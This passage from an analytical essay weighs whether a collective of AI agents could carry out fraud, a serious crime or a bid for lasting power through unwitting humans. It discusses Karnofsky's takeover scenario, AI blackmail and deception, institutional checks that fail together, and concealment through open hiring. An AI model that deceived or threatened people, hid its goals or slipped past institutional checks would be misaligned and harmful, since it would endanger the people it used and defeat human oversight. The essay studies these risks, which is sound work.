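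In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems have other ways to keep people quiet, including blackmail. But a worker who is being threatened is no longer unwitting, so blackmail doesn't establish everything the premise was supposed to.

### Premise 5: institutions that miss the connection

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against both misuse and misaligned AI should lie outside the model. Financial controls, safety regulations and similar rules already apply to important decisions, and a harmful project would have to get past several layers of them. An email filter can block a phishing message without any information about who wrote it or why. Similarly, a supplier that screens orders for dangerous materials can stop a project without seeing any of the other pieces. The argument therefore needs another premise alongside premise 5, that no single check blocks a piece the collective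 can't do without.

They think institutions will need more help than the title of their essay may suggest. They expect hospitals and companies to take decades to adopt AI widely, but the 2026 essay adds that this doesn't protect anyone from attackers, who don't have to wait for a slow organisation to change. Against misuse they rely on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and they think governments have invested too little in it. They had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government even on measures, such as independent audits, that people who disagree about AI support.

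They prefer resilience to restrictions on powerful models partly because restrictions would delay the wide availability of similar models by only a few months. They also admit that the change may be rough. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites before defences improved. That history is more reassuring about harms that society can survive and learn from, such as fraud, than about a single crime that kills many people, because defences would improve only after the deaths.

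The deepest disagreement is about whether the checks would fail separately or together. Suppose a project has to pass five checks, and each would stop it 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, the project gets through all five about 17% of the time. If they share the same blind spot, so that whatever passes one passes them all, it gets through 70% of the time. Karnofsky fears the second situation because banks and police forces would depend on AI systems that might side with the collective. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders more than attackers, since defenders can examine the inside of their own systems and attackers usually can't.

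Current evidence doesn't fully support either view. The Indian test of mule detection suggests that institutions can link the parts of a scheme when all of them appear in one set of records. The parts of an agent collective's project would be spread across several banks, hiring sites and landlords, which have no shared system for comparing them. There is also no evidence so far that a bank's own AI systems have conspired with a customer. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before any takeover, but notes that civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs and can still turn from quiet to open fighting very quickly.

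### Premise 6: what unwitting people add

Unwitting people have to be better than the alternatives in at least some respect, or a sensible collective wouldn't bother to deceive anyone.

| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting people | A real name, a real address and no guilty behaviour | They can't judge what the project needs, and may talk |
| Knowing accomplices | They can use judgement and take the last step | They can blackmail the organiser or testify |
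| Stolen accounts | Nobody has to agree to anything | The owner eventually notices |
| Robots | They do physical work and don't get suspicious | They have no legal name, and somebody has to buy and house them |
| Open, lawful hiring | Staff can ask questions and stay for years | It needs a legal employer and leaves records |

Most of the human allies in Karnofsky's essay would know whom they were helping. AI systems might win them over with deception, threats, or honest promises such as "We're probably going to end up in charge somehow". Karnofsky mentions unwitting people only as one possibility, such as workers who help manufacture robots with hidden controls. The Russian cases suggest that people willing to knowingly help with violent crimes aren't very scarce. People willing to knowingly take part in a mass killing must be far rarer, but a collective might need only one or two.

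Stolen accounts are plentiful, as the market in bank passwords showed, but thieves with a password still needed a mule to get the money out. For other purposes, an agent may not need anyone's account. Karnofsky points out that customers can rent server time from Amazon without appearing in person, so a collective that mainly needed computing power would have less use for intermediaries than one that needed a workshop.

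Robots are improving quickly. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an Anthropic announcement that describes robots controlled by Fable 5.2 solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, the model did better than most AI systems designed specifically for robots. Robots like these could eventually replace the workshop worker who assembles the parts and sees enough to become suspicious. They wouldn't replace the person who signed the lease, and until robots are common in public, one collecting a parcel would attract more attention than a human courier.

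A capable collective might also do better without deceit. It could set up a company, say openly that an AI runs it, and hire people at good wages for lawful work. Karnofsky suggests something similar in a footnote, where AI systems sign contracts digitally and pay people who are willing to deal with them. RentAHuman's many applicants show that plenty of people don't mind working for an AI. Employees who know that an AI employs them can ask what a machine is for, handle problems such as a leaking pipe, and stay for years, and there is no cover story for them to see through.

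This is a strong argument against the idea that a collective would lie to everyone it hires. It is less reassuring about the risk, because people can know who employs them without knowing the purpose of their work, as was the case for most workers at Oak Ridge. A collective with a harmful goal could hire openly, answer nearly every question truthfully and conceal only that goal. Its staff would still be unwitting in the sense that matters most, and they would see few of the signs that help people recognise a fake job, such as missing products or unpaid wages.

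Open hiring has drawbacks, however. The company would need a bank account, which normally requires naming a human. It would also need to file tax returns and have somebody answer official letters, and a regulator could inspect its premises. A collective that hoped to last for decades might find this well worth the trouble, but one that planned to commit a single crime next week would gain little from it.

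### Which premises each kind of harm needs

Every kind of harm needs the first five premises in some form, but the amount that each one demands varies greatly.

| Premise | Fraud | Serious single crime | Lasting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal | Many people already have it | A few people have it | An ambitious operator, or agents that form the goal themselves |
| 2. Money and persuasion | Very little | A modest amount | A steady income for years |
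| 3. Innocent pieces | One account is often enough | All but the last step | Mostly ordinary business |
| 4. Acceptance and silence | One mule for a few days | A few people until the act | Many people for years |
| 5. Institutions fail | For long enough to move the money | Once | Again and again |
| 6. Unwitting people add something | Yes, accounts | Perhaps, before the last step | Perhaps, but open hiring may work better |

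All six premises already hold for fraud, except that gangs, not agent collectives, are in charge. The total damage could be large if agents made such frauds much cheaper to run. But the damage would be of a familiar kind, and banks could learn from each case.

The argument for a single serious crime depends most on premise 3. Institutions have to fail only once, and later confessions can't undo the harm, so a crime whose last step could look innocent would be very dangerous. The evidence suggests such crimes are rare. A collective that used one knowing accomplice for the last step, and unwitting people for everything before it, would avoid much of the difficulty of making that step look innocent. That mixture seems more likely than a plot in which every person involved is unwitting.

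A collective seeking lasting power runs a greater risk of exposure the longer it operates, because each year brings more tax returns, more inspections and more chances for somebody to report it. It also needs income throughout. Fraud could provide that income, but every victim would have a reason to complain, and investigators could trace a single frozen account to the building it paid for. Honest work would be safer, so the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index matters more for this kind of harm than for the other two.
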